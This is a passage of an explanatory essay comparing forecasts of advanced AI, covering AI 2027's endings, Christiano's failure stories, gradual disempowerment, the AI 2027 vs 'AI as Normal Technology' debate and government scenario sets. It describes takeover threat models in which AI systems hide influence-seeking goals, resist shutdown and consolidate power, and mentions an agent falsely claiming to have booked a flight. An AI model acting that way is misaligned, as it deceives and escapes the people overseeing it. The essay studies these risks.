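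In the other, "going out with a bang", training happens to produce systems that seek influence, much as competition can produce greedy companies. They behave well while that helps them gain influence. Then a war or some other shock makes a few of them fail, the failures spread, and people are left with powerful systems they can't remove. The breakdown is sudden, but it is hard to reverse because people have spent years giving these systems important work.

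Jan Kulveit, who bet against AI 2027's accuracy, described the slow kind of failure with several colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies have served people partly because they needed people. A state that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes has to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over the work, states and companies need people less, so people can lose influence even if no AI tries to seize power.

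AI 2027's race ending combines a gradual handover with a sudden attack. Gatlen regards this slow takeover as the least a misaligned AI could manage, and expects an AI as capable as Agent-5 to take over much faster. The race ending differs from Christiano's "whimper" scenario mainly because its AIs already have hidden goals while people are handing over power. Anyone who could read those goals in time would discover the danger, whereas in the whimper scenario there might be no hidden goals to find.

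### What separates the failures

Stories about AI takeover differ mainly in how suddenly AI becomes far more capable, whether one system or many end up in control, and what goals those systems have. A sudden leap can leave many systems in control, as in Andrew Critch's "flash economy", where several become superintelligent within months and divide the world among themselves. Kokotajlo once described roughly the opposite, a gradual takeoff in which one AI buys more hardware, improves itself and eventually outgrows its competitors.

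Fast and slow stories also need different explanations. A fast story has to explain how an AI could become so powerful before anyone reacts, and a slow one has to explain why people keep using AI for years while things go wrong. The usual explanation for the slow stories is that any company or country that stops will fall behind its competitors. Evidence that governments can restrain AI companies would therefore weaken the slow stories considerably, but it would weaken the fast ones less, because in those governments have little time to act.

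Slow stories also depend on how well people can fix misbehaving AI as problems appear. People stay in control if the fixes always work, and a series of obvious disasters will probably make them stop if the fixes never work. The most dangerous case may be in between, where each fix works well enough to justify carrying on until one fails.

Researchers have disagreed widely about which of these failures is most likely. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) reported answers from 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers they had contacted in August 2020. Respondents supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of these causes was: takeover by a single superintelligence, Christiano's two failures, a war made possible by AI, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

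The median probability for each of the five named causes was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other" was 20 per cent. Individual answers varied much more than these medians. A quarter of respondents gave the single superintelligence 5 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. Each option had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. On average, answers were between 9 and 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the option. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, that average would have been about 28 points.

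The respondents weren't very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for the single-superintelligence scenario since entering the field, though some may have done so only because they decided another catastrophe would probably come first. The survey shows that people who agree AI could destroy humanity's future can disagree about nearly everything that leads up to it, but it is too old to show what researchers think in 2026.

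### When a changed ending is substantive

A different ending isn't always a disagreement. The same authors wrote both endings of AI 2027, which share everything up to the committee's vote, and Veld thought his own ending could have gone the other way. A changed ending is substantive if it requires a different cause or calls for different action while people can still act. If AIs killed everyone with drones instead of a bioweapon, people would still need to stop misaligned AIs from running everything, although the difference would matter to a biosecurity specialist. But if Agent-4 resists shutdown instead of accepting it, people have to secure every escape route before confronting it.

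Two stories set in the same year can imply opposite precautions. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, one company has enough of a lead to pause and build a safer AI, so a government might want to protect that lead or merge the other companies into the leader. In Veld's version of 2027, the leading company, OpenBrain, has a misaligned AI, Agent-4, and a trailing company has a trustworthy one, Elara-3. A government that had merged the companies into OpenBrain in the spring would have lost Elara-3, its best means of checking Agent-4. Veld's president eventually moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to the trailing company.

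The precautions can also be the same when the dates differ. Veld's treaty works because people have already invested in ways to check what AI chips are doing, and even then it takes nearly a year to make enough of the special chips that Consensus-1 needs. A government expecting the same crisis in 2035 would need the same technology, as would one expecting Yitz's chip shortage to end in the early 2030s with no treaty in place. The extra time would affect how much each government should spend this year, but not what it should build.

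One reply is that governments needn't choose between these stories, because some measures help in all of them. *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), recommends testing which policies hold up across a range of futures. When a reader tried to use the 2020 survey to compare research fields, one of the three researchers replied that some kinds of cooperation would probably make both misaligned AI and war less likely.

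A broad measure can remove more risk than one that targets a single kind of failure. Suppose five kinds of failure each account for 15 per cent of the total risk, and unknown causes account for the other 25 per cent. Completely preventing one kind removes 15 per cent of the risk, while making all five a quarter less likely removes almost 19 per cent.

The same researcher warned, however, that comparing aims as general as "improving cooperation" makes little sense, and that specific plans are more useful. Specific measures are rarely equally helpful in every story:

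| Measure | AI 2027's race ending | Veld's scenario | Christiano's whimper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI models from theft | China falls further behind, which weakens the case for racing | Agent-4 loses its first way out | Little effect |
| Examine AI for hidden goals | May expose the AI before people depend on it | Helps to expose Agent-4, though the results are disputed | May find nothing wrong |
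| Limit which decisions people may hand to AI | Slows the handover | Keeps some weapons out of Agent-4's control | Addresses the main cause |
| Agree with rival countries to slow down | Removes much of the reason to race | Could bring a treaty before the crisis | Reduces the pressure to hand over more decisions |

An agreement to slow down comes closest to helping in all three. AI Futures Project has since made such an agreement its main recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the proposal starts from a timeline similar to AI 2027's but is a wish list rather than another prediction.

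Even this measure would help more in some stories than in others. If the danger is an AI with hidden goals, thirteen extra years could give researchers time to learn how to detect and prevent them. If the danger is that people gradually hand over their decisions, AI well below superintelligence could cause it. Without limits on what people may delegate, the handover could be largely complete by 2040.

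## AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

Yitz and Veld changed the politics of AI 2027 but kept most of its account of how AI becomes powerful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject that account. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) came out two weeks after AI 2027, by coincidence, and readers soon treated the two as opposite ends of a debate. The two groups of authors debated in public for several months, and in November 2025 they published a joint article listing eleven points of agreement. Each side accepts several of these points for reasons the other rejects.

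### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to have similarly profound effects. But they think those effects will take decades, because AI methods, AI products and people's use of the products advance at different speeds. Narayanan illustrates these stages in conference slides that share the essay's title. A large language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is a product, and people who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. The next stage is adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology.

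The early stages also depend on the later ones, since developers learn from use what they need to fix. In *Lab vs. Life* (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, Newman illustrates this with the pair's comparison of a chess program and self-driving cars. AlphaZero needed about three hours of playing against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because each version has to perform well on real roads before its makers can safely collect data for the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important work to resemble driving more than chess. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

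Narayanan and Kapoor make a largely separate argument about safety. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. People today have far more power than their distant ancestors, with nearly the same genes, so power must come from something besides raw intelligence. How dangerous an AI is therefore depends partly on what people let it do. Its owners can audit it, monitor it, limit its access to what its job requires, and use simpler, trusted AIs to watch it. They also doubt that AI will far surpass people at tasks such as predicting elections, where chance limits everyone. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people can control AI without outwitting a superintelligence or giving it exactly their own values.

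In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reduce their view to a claim about causes. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, and that many limits on its power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They add that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument, or the reverse.

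### How AI 2027 gets round the obstacle

In AI 2027, the most important user of AI is the company that makes it. OpenBrain uses its coding agents for its own research and reaches superintelligence before most of the economy has adapted to earlier models. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends this assumption on the grounds that AI companies face little regulation, are very skilled at using AI, and already use their latest models for their own work. Apart from these companies, the scenario mainly needs the government and the military to adopt AI. The team thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals, when the boldest users will set the pace.

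Evidence that hospitals adopt AI slowly therefore does not challenge the core of AI 2027. To challenge it, a critic would have to show that something outside the AI company also slows the research inside it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is the case, because they expect the most capable AI to need lessons that can only be learned from real-world use.

Suppose each generation of AI takes six months of research, then eighteen months of use before its makers know what to fix. An AI that makes research 25 times faster cuts the six months to about a week, but the whole cycle only shortens from 24 months to a little over 18, which makes it 1.3 times as fast. A company that could skip the eighteen months of use would finish each cycle in about a week, 100 times as fast as before. In this example, whether research can speed itself up depends on how much of the eighteen months of use is unavoidable.

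The AI Futures Project thinks the wait depends on how much data AI needs. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades. If the AI in the example could learn the same lessons from a tenth of the use, each cycle would take about two months and progress would be almost twelve times as fast. The team sees no reason to assume AI will never learn as efficiently as people do.

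One could reply that teenagers have sixteen years of experience of the physical world before their first driving lesson. Learning efficiently also doesn't help with information an AI never sees, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that firms keep a lot of valuable knowledge secret or never write it down. But their argument looks weakest for AI research. An AI company already has the code, the experts and their unwritten habits in-house, and can try out a new model on its staff the same day.

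### Eleven agreements

In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a list of what they had in common. The result appeared in Asterisk magazine as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025). Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen represented AI 2027.

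They use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

The table sorts the teams' remaining disagreements on each point into four types. The teams may agree that something matters but disagree about how much (size), disagree about what causes what (mechanism), use a word differently (definition), or disagree about what people should protect or risk (values).

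| Both teams accept | AI 2027 team's view | Narayanan and Kapoor's view | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists | Bottlenecks remain until AI can do nearly everything | Many bottlenecks lie outside the AI | Mechanism |
| Strong AGI within ten years would not be normal | This will more likely than not happen | This would mean their view had failed | Mechanism |
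| AI may soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | Some scores show how close automated research is | High scores don't make real work easy to automate | Size |
| Strong AGI probably won't come before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple tasks then | Only just true | Strong AGI is nowhere near | Size |
| AI will be at least as important as the internet | It will soon be far more important | It will follow the path of earlier major technologies | Size |
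| Alignment is unsolved | Strong AGI will defeat other safeguards | Other safeguards will help to manage AI | Mechanism |
| Today's AI must not control critical systems | It might do so one day, after rigorous proof of safety | People should stay in charge | Values |
| Developers should be open and accept audits | Shared | Shared | Little |
| Governments need more expertise in AI | Shared | Shared | Little |
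| Spreading AI through the economy is generally good | Shared | Shared | Little |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be bad | AI research could well produce an explosion | Lack of real-world data and other limits could prevent one | Mechanism |

### Agreeing for different reasons

Several of the agreements are so broad that people with very different forecasts can accept them. Someone who gives strong AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving before 2029 and someone who gives it a 1 per cent chance can both say it "probably" won't, although their odds differ by a factor of 66. According to Asterisk, the medians of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were 2030, 2035 and 2033, so Kokotajlo was close to rejecting the statement. Similarly, "at least as important as the internet" sets only a minimum, and the teams disagree about how far AI will exceed it.

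The agreement about simple tasks is more informative. None of the authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They mean it might sometimes fail in ways no travel agent would, perhaps by giving up halfway and then claiming to have booked the ticket. The AI 2027 team thinks developers will plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer, so the two sides' forecasts don't diverge until the mid-2030s.

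Two of the agreements are conditional. Both sides accept that strong AGI within ten years would not be normal and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, but they disagree about how likely either is. Such agreements still matter, because Narayanan and Kapoor have publicly accepted that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the decade. They think it could remain helpful if this takes longer.

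They also understand the term "AGI" differently. For Narayanan and Kapoor, whether something is strong AGI depends on both the system and its surroundings, so a company couldn't produce it in a laboratory and release it afterwards. Chalmers's method of elimination can test whether this dispute is only about a word. Without using the term, one can still ask whether a system that has never worked outside its maker's offices could do almost any desk job as well as the best people. The AI 2027 team thinks it could, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it couldn't. So they disagree about how AI acquires abilities as well as about the word.

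Both sides agree that AI is normal until strong AGI exists, but a footnote adds a reservation. If AI goes slowly from matching the best people at most jobs to matching them at nearly all, the AI 2027 team thinks it may stop being normal somewhat before the end of that process. This could matter a great deal, because in their scenario progress begins to accelerate with automated coding, well before AI can do everything. A commenter on the article asked what would happen if AI did 60 or 70 per cent of AI research tasks while people still supplied the ideas. According to the shared statement, research should then speed up, but not dramatically. If it did speed up dramatically, the AI 2027 team could cite the footnote, and Narayanan and Kapoor could no longer rely on a point they thought both sides had accepted.

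### From benchmark scores to useful work

According to the joint article, both sides believe there is an important gap between benchmark scores and usefulness, but they disagree about its size. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, which rewards recall of legal knowledge, but practising law also requires skills that are hard to test in an exam. In their view, the easier a task is to score, the less it usually resembles professional work.

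This would explain why AI systems keep doing better on tests than at work, but it doesn't show that all tests are equally poor guides to work. The AI 2027 team relies especially on RE-Bench and HCAST, sets of research and software tasks, as evidence about AI research. A test of research engineering problems is presumably a better guide to research engineering than the bar exam is to practicing law.

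A disagreement over the length of a delay can be as serious as one over mechanism. In the AI 2027 timelines forecast, Lifland estimated that, without help from AI, it would take about two years to overcome the obstacles between AI that can do well-specified coding projects and a superhuman coder. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years. These figures measure different things, since AI could automate coding decades before it could do every job. But Lifland's gap delays AI 2027's scenario by a couple of years, while a gap of several decades in AI research would rule it out.

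The difference in size probably has an underlying mechanism as well. A company can work by itself on Lifland's obstacles, such as very large codebases and tasks without ready-made tests. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will also need to learn from real-world use, which better models alone can't provide.

### Whether AI is already spreading fast

The two sides also disagree about how widely AI is used today. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from a company that sells AI, states that 40 per cent of American employees use AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption that AI reached in two. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on hours of use. They cite a finding that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. If 40 per cent of workers accounted for all of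 those hours, each used AI for an average of half an hour to three and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

The same thing happens with doctors. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as typing up dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

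Narayanan and Kapoor also dislike a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. They argue that those users were mostly curious people trying a free product, and a year later the total had apparently only doubled. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. They define deployment as giving people access to AI, and say diffusion happens only when people change how they work.

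Much of this dispute is about the definition of "adoption". If both sides stopped using the word, they could agree on how many people have tried AI, how often they use it and what they use it for, but they would still disagree about which of these matters. The AI 2027 team doesn't think hours of use measure importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It suggests looking at spending on AI, which has been growing very quickly. Spending is a better measure than sign-ups, because people rarely keep paying for something useless, but it doesn't show whether a hospital has reorganised its wards.

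The evidence also varies between industries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives one to four years for coding assistants to become widespread among software developers. AI that matches doctors' diagnoses in research settings often needs three to five more years for approval, training and integration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the evidence on diffusion mixed, and adds that people who expect rapid diffusion care less about current adoption than about far more capable systems, which might learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. Today's adoption figures are therefore weak evidence about AI 2027, whose authors also expect AI to spread fairly gradually before strong AGI.

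### What happened to programmers

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) covers the profession where AI is most advanced. It divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that people can rely on and that somebody is accountable for. AI has greatly sped up the building, but engineers still have to work out what users need, check the result, and understand the system well enough to do both.

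Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more software releases. Amdahl's law, which Newman had used against AI 2027's takeoff, shows what this could mean. Suppose building takes a share f of the work, AI makes it eight times faster, and everything else goes at its old speed. An overall gain of 30 per cent then requires

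1 / [(1 − f) + f / 8] = 1.3,

which gives f ≈ 0.26. An earlier review of studies found that developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time coding, so 26 per cent is plausible. Even if AI then did the building instantly, the overall gain would rise only to 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 36 per cent. This is rough, because lines of code are a poor measure of speed and releases vary in size. But it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that perfecting the building stage would add little to what AI has already done.

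Narayanan and Kapoor find little sign of mass layoffs either. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to say so, and AI can reduce employment without layoffs if firms hire fewer people. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that software employment is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

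All this is also consistent with AI 2027 so far. The AI 2027 team agreed in 2025 that when AI automates one part of a job, the other parts become the bottleneck. They would say that deciding and checking are also mental work, which a capable enough AI could do. An AI company's internal research also differs from a bank's software because nobody outside the company depends on an experimental training run. The company can therefore let AI try a thousand ideas and throw most of them away.

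Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will always have decisions left to make. Once AI can make a given decision for everyone, making it well gives no company an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. Their argument about delivery depends partly on the limits of current AI, which they consider too unreliable to ship important code unchecked. If it became reliable, they write, society could still choose to hold people responsible through laws and professional norms. Here they are recommending a future as well as predicting one, as they acknowledge in their guide. Newman concluded that their view rests mostly on the prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to depart from the pattern of past technologies, and on people choosing to keep supervising it.

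AI 2027 describes people making the opposite choice under pressure from competitors. A liability law could stop a bank from shipping code that nobody has read, but it would do much less to stop an AI company from using such code in its own experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is therefore stronger on how AI will affect employment in the next few years than on whether a few companies could automate their own research.

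### Policies for a risk nobody can measure

The agreements on policy are more robust than those on forecasts, because a law can work equally well for people who support it for different reasons. A government can hire an auditor to examine a new model without deciding whether the auditor is more likely to find signs of a coming intelligence explosion or an ordinary security flaw. By the decision test, the teams' disagreement about superintelligence is minor for these measures.

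The disagreement becomes substantive when a policy has serious downsides. The AI Futures Project now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can respond quickly to unforeseen harms.

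Part of this disagreement follows from the different forecasts, but part concerns how to act under uncertainty. Suppose a long delay would sacrifice some benefits but might prevent a catastrophe 100 times as bad as losing them. A simple calculation favours the delay if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe. In FRI's study of two camps, the median sceptic put the risk from AI at 0.12 per cent and the median concerned participant put it at 20 per cent, so they would reach opposite conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation because there is no record of similar events and no precise model to base a probability on. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

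The AI 2027 team replies that other risks have the same problem. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters gave nuclear war before 2050 a chance of 16 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 40 per cent or more, yet governments still prepare for it. The team also recalls early March 2020, when some people considered a pandemic too speculative to act on because predicting one required several unproven assumptions. This is a good argument against ignoring AI risk, but a weaker one for any particular measure with serious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose doing nothing, and the team's examples don't show that the benefits of a delay to 2040 would outweigh its drawbacks.

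### What would change their minds

Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, treated self-improving AI as a crux and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it. They replied in their guide that it isn't a crux for them, because they think limits outside the system would keep even a self-improving AI from becoming superintelligent. Sabien's method requires a question that matters to both sides, so this one doesn't qualify as it stands. But in a footnote to the guide, they concede that they could be entirely wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make it more likely that they are.

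Many readers became more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's view after GPT-5 disappointed them, but Narayanan and Kapoor told them that this was a mistake. Their argument allows capabilities to keep rising quickly, so neither a weak model nor a brilliant one should change anyone's mind about it. That position is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test by watching new models. In a conversation with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan reportedly named a more useful sign, a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would show that AI could handle ordinary life without years of adjustment to each use.

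The AI 2027 authors named no comparable event in the joint article. Their medians had moved from 2028, 2031 and 2031 at publication to 2030, 2035 and 2033, partly because of events, so evidence does change their dates. The rest of their view depends on an expectation they stated in their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI research will enter a self-improving loop within two to ten years, with results that make most arguments about AI's limits irrelevant. If AI did most of the work at a leading company for several years and progress hardly accelerated, they would have to give up that expectation as well as change their dates.

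The teams do disagree about a few things that can be measured sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI 2027 team thinks there is probably some room to improve on the best human forecasters, though perhaps not much, and sees no reason to think human persuasion is near the limit. The forecasting prediction is easier to test, because events settle the questions. An experiment in which AI persuades people to give to charity, for example, wouldn't settle the persuasion prediction, since giving may not be against their interests.

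Neither result would settle the larger dispute. An AI could beat every forecasting team and still need years of use in hospitals, or lose to them and still automate the engineering at an AI company. Both sides say they want better indicators. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that evaluates AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They think those abilities are necessary for a large impact but not always sufficient.

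The AI 2027 team's "Automated Coder" milestone may provide a more direct test. A company reaches it when it would rather lose its human engineers than its coding AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that engineers' main value lies in deciding what to build and answering for the result. If they are right, few companies should prefer the AI soon. An AI company might do so earlier than others because its researchers could decide what to build. The evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be strong only if companies whose customers hold them responsible for software failures also preferred the AI.

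## Scenario sets made for policymakers

Governments can't wait for the AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor to settle their disagreement, so some planners write several scenarios and ask how a policy would fare in each. Officials will read only a few scenarios, so planners have to decide which differences between possible futures justify a separate one.

The think tank CFG went through this process between August 2024 and April 2025. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains the resulting five scenarios, each with two endings. The British government and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have published similar sets.

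### Cutting 81 futures to five

CFG and the British planners both used a method called morphological analysis. Planners choose a few parameters, list the values each can take, write out every combination and remove those that don't make sense. CFG chose the method because it can handle more than two variables and because Norway had used it in security planning.

Suppose a foreign ministry picks four parameters with three values each:

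- AI progress is slow, steady or fast.
- One developer is far ahead, a few are close together, or many are.
- The United States and China have a treaty that limits dangerous AI, compete much as they do now, or are in an arms race.
- The worst harm from AI is minor, comes from people misusing it, or comes from AI that its makers can't control.

This gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations, which the ministry reduces as follows.

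| Step | Reason | Futures left |
|---|---|---|
| List every combination | – | 81 |
| Remove slow progress with an arms race or uncontrollable AI | Weak AI isn't worth racing for and is easy to switch off | 66 |
| Remove an arms race with one developer far ahead | A race needs close rivals | 60 |
| Remove a treaty with many developers | So many would be too hard to police | 52 |
| Merge the ten futures with slow progress | AI isn't a diplomatic priority in any of them | 43 |
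| In the rest, ignore the pace of progress and the number of developers | They affect the ministry's deadlines but not its tasks | 10 |
| Drop the three faster futures with only minor harm | Existing plans can cope | 7 |
| Merge the two serious harms under a treaty, and again in an arms race | The task is to save the treaty or stop the race, whatever the harm | 5 |

The ministry has five scenarios left: slow progress, a treaty under strain, a dangerous arms race, ordinary competition with serious misuse, and ordinary competition with uncontrollable AI.

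The first three cuts are claims about the world that anyone can dispute, for example by arguing that a country far behind might race hardest. The last four depend on the ministry's job. An employment ministry could start from the same 52 futures and keep just three (slow, steady and fast progress), because it cares mainly about how many jobs AI can do. The two ministries would publish very different sets even though they agree about what might happen.

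### How CFG chose its parameters

According to the Centre for Future Generations, its team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or what to put in an international agreement. The team then looked for parameters in the middle of the causal chain, dropping "upstream" ones, which matter mostly through their effects on others, and "downstream" ones, which mostly follow from others. Job losses were downstream because they depend largely on how well AI can work alone.

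Nine yes-or-no questions remained:

- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times faster?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to keep AI aligned when people can no longer judge its work?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all others?
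- Can anyone download very powerful models?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to win an AI race?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agreed to restrict dangerous AI?

This step removed differences that people elsewhere have argued over for years. CFG classed a very sudden takeoff, in which a company goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence within a month, as upstream because it mostly makes misalignment more likely. CFG also classed a Chinese move against Taiwan, which stops progress in Yitz's story, as upstream. The question about research speed has the same answer whether AI makes research three or 25 times faster. The scenarios therefore barely reflect Newman's dispute with the AI 2027 team over the length of takeoff.

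CFG also classed the security of AI companies as upstream, because theft matters mainly by spreading powerful models and helping China catch up. That makes sense for describing outcomes, but security may be the most useful item on the list for an official, because a government can change it directly.

### From 512 combinations to about ten

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. CFG's team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that it could exclude, which is easier than judging every full combination, since there are only 144 pairs. It describes four exclusions:

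- Alignment is unsolved, but AI can't speed up research. The team thought misalignment mattered less in such a world.
- One developer is far ahead, America leads China only narrowly, and there is no treaty. The team thought these couldn't all be true.
- Very powerful models are free to download, but nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team considered this plausible but less useful to plan for.
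- America and China are in an arms race, but AI can't speed up research. The team thought governments wouldn't see enough at stake.

CFG doesn't say how many combinations survived. If these were the only rules, the number would be

512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210.

The team grouped the remaining futures into about ten narratives. The rules would thus have removed 59 per cent of the original list, and the grouping would have reduced what was left by about 95 per cent. As in the ministry's case, most of the reduction came from judgments about which futures were similar enough to belong in the same narrative.

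For those judgments, CFG's own staff asked whether changing one answer "meaningfully altered the scenario's implications" or only produced a minor deviation from the same narrative. For example, they started with a world in which AI speeds up research, America's lead is narrow and there is no treaty, then checked whether freely available models or a solution to alignment would change what policymakers needed to decide. If not, that variation didn't get its own scenario. This method combines the story test with the decision test.

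CFG's published account contains two slips that would mislead anyone trying to repeat the exercise. CFG writes that its third exclusion removed cases with powerful open models and no misuse, but the code printed beside this explanation removes the cases with misuse. The finished scenarios match the explanation, since one of them is about criminals exploiting an open model. CFG also defines a narrow American lead as less than a year in one place and at least a year in another.

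### Where the stories branch

Twenty outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland from the AI 2027 team, reviewed the drafts. CFG excluded people with direct ties to industry. It had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but reviewers suggested that rival states might act cautiously for years. CFG decided that the two outcomes called for different policies and wrote an ending for each.

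| Scenario | Situation | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits | *A bright winter*: AI shares crash, but cheap and useful AI spreads | *Decentralised mayhem*: hackers exploit an open model |
| Big AI | A few companies sell capable agents | *The agent economy*: digital workers bring growth but leave labour behind | *Silicon blackmail*: governments can't challenge the companies |
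| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | *Licensed Utopia*: progress continues under control | *Unstable Pause*: competition starts again |
| Arms Race | America and China compete through state-backed projects | *Hot War*: an invasion of Taiwan | *Multipolar World*: long rivalry without direct conflict |
| Take-off | AI fully automates AI research | *The Cognitive Revolution*: equally capable AI | *Loss of Control*: AI systems try to consolidate power |

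The reason the two endings differ depends on the scenario. In Plateau, the leading company makes a last attempt in 2027 with five times as much computing power as any earlier public model. The gains are modest in CFG's first ending but large in its second, where a rival also releases a similar model for anyone to download and a research group breaks the safeguards within months. In Take-off, the AI has the same research ability in both endings.

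CFG used the same text for related scenarios until an event separated them. If two scenarios are identical until mid-2027, officials can't tell from anything they observe in 2026 which one is coming. Any measure needed in only one of them must be ready beforehand or quick to introduce.

### What the British and OECD planners treated as decisive

British planners drew up their first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains that they defined two extremes for each of five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics), which made 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13. The experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, whereas CFG's staff had chosen their scenarios themselves.

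The 2026 edition is a full revision that adds labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. Comparing the editions shows which differences the planners no longer considered important. They merged the old set's two scenarios about misaligned AI because the stories overlapped, even though their safety scores of 4 and 1 were almost as far apart as the scale allowed.

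The planners used the free place for a new scenario, Augmented Growth, partly to balance the risks with more opportunities. It has the same level of AI capability as another scenario, Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI replaces many office workers, unemployment reaches recession levels and much of the profit goes abroad.

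*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, would place both in a single scenario because it sorts futures only by how fast AI improves. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It scores AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and robotics, and describes eight variations with an unusual mix of abilities, such as "Forgetful AI".

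Superintelligence is one of those variations, even though many people worried about AI consider the difference between matching humans and far exceeding them the most important one of all. The OECD's scale runs from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning roughly human level. In the main "Progress Accelerates" scenario, AI scores 5 on seven of the nine abilities, so the scale can show little of what superintelligence would add.

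| | CFG | Government Office for Science | Hobbs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main variables | Pace of progress, and whether one developer dominates | Capability, access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation | Pace of progress |
| Size of the set | 5 scenarios, 10 endings | 5 scenarios | 4 scenarios, 8 variations |
| Probabilities | None | None | None |
| Date of the evidence | April 2025 | 2026 | October 2025 |

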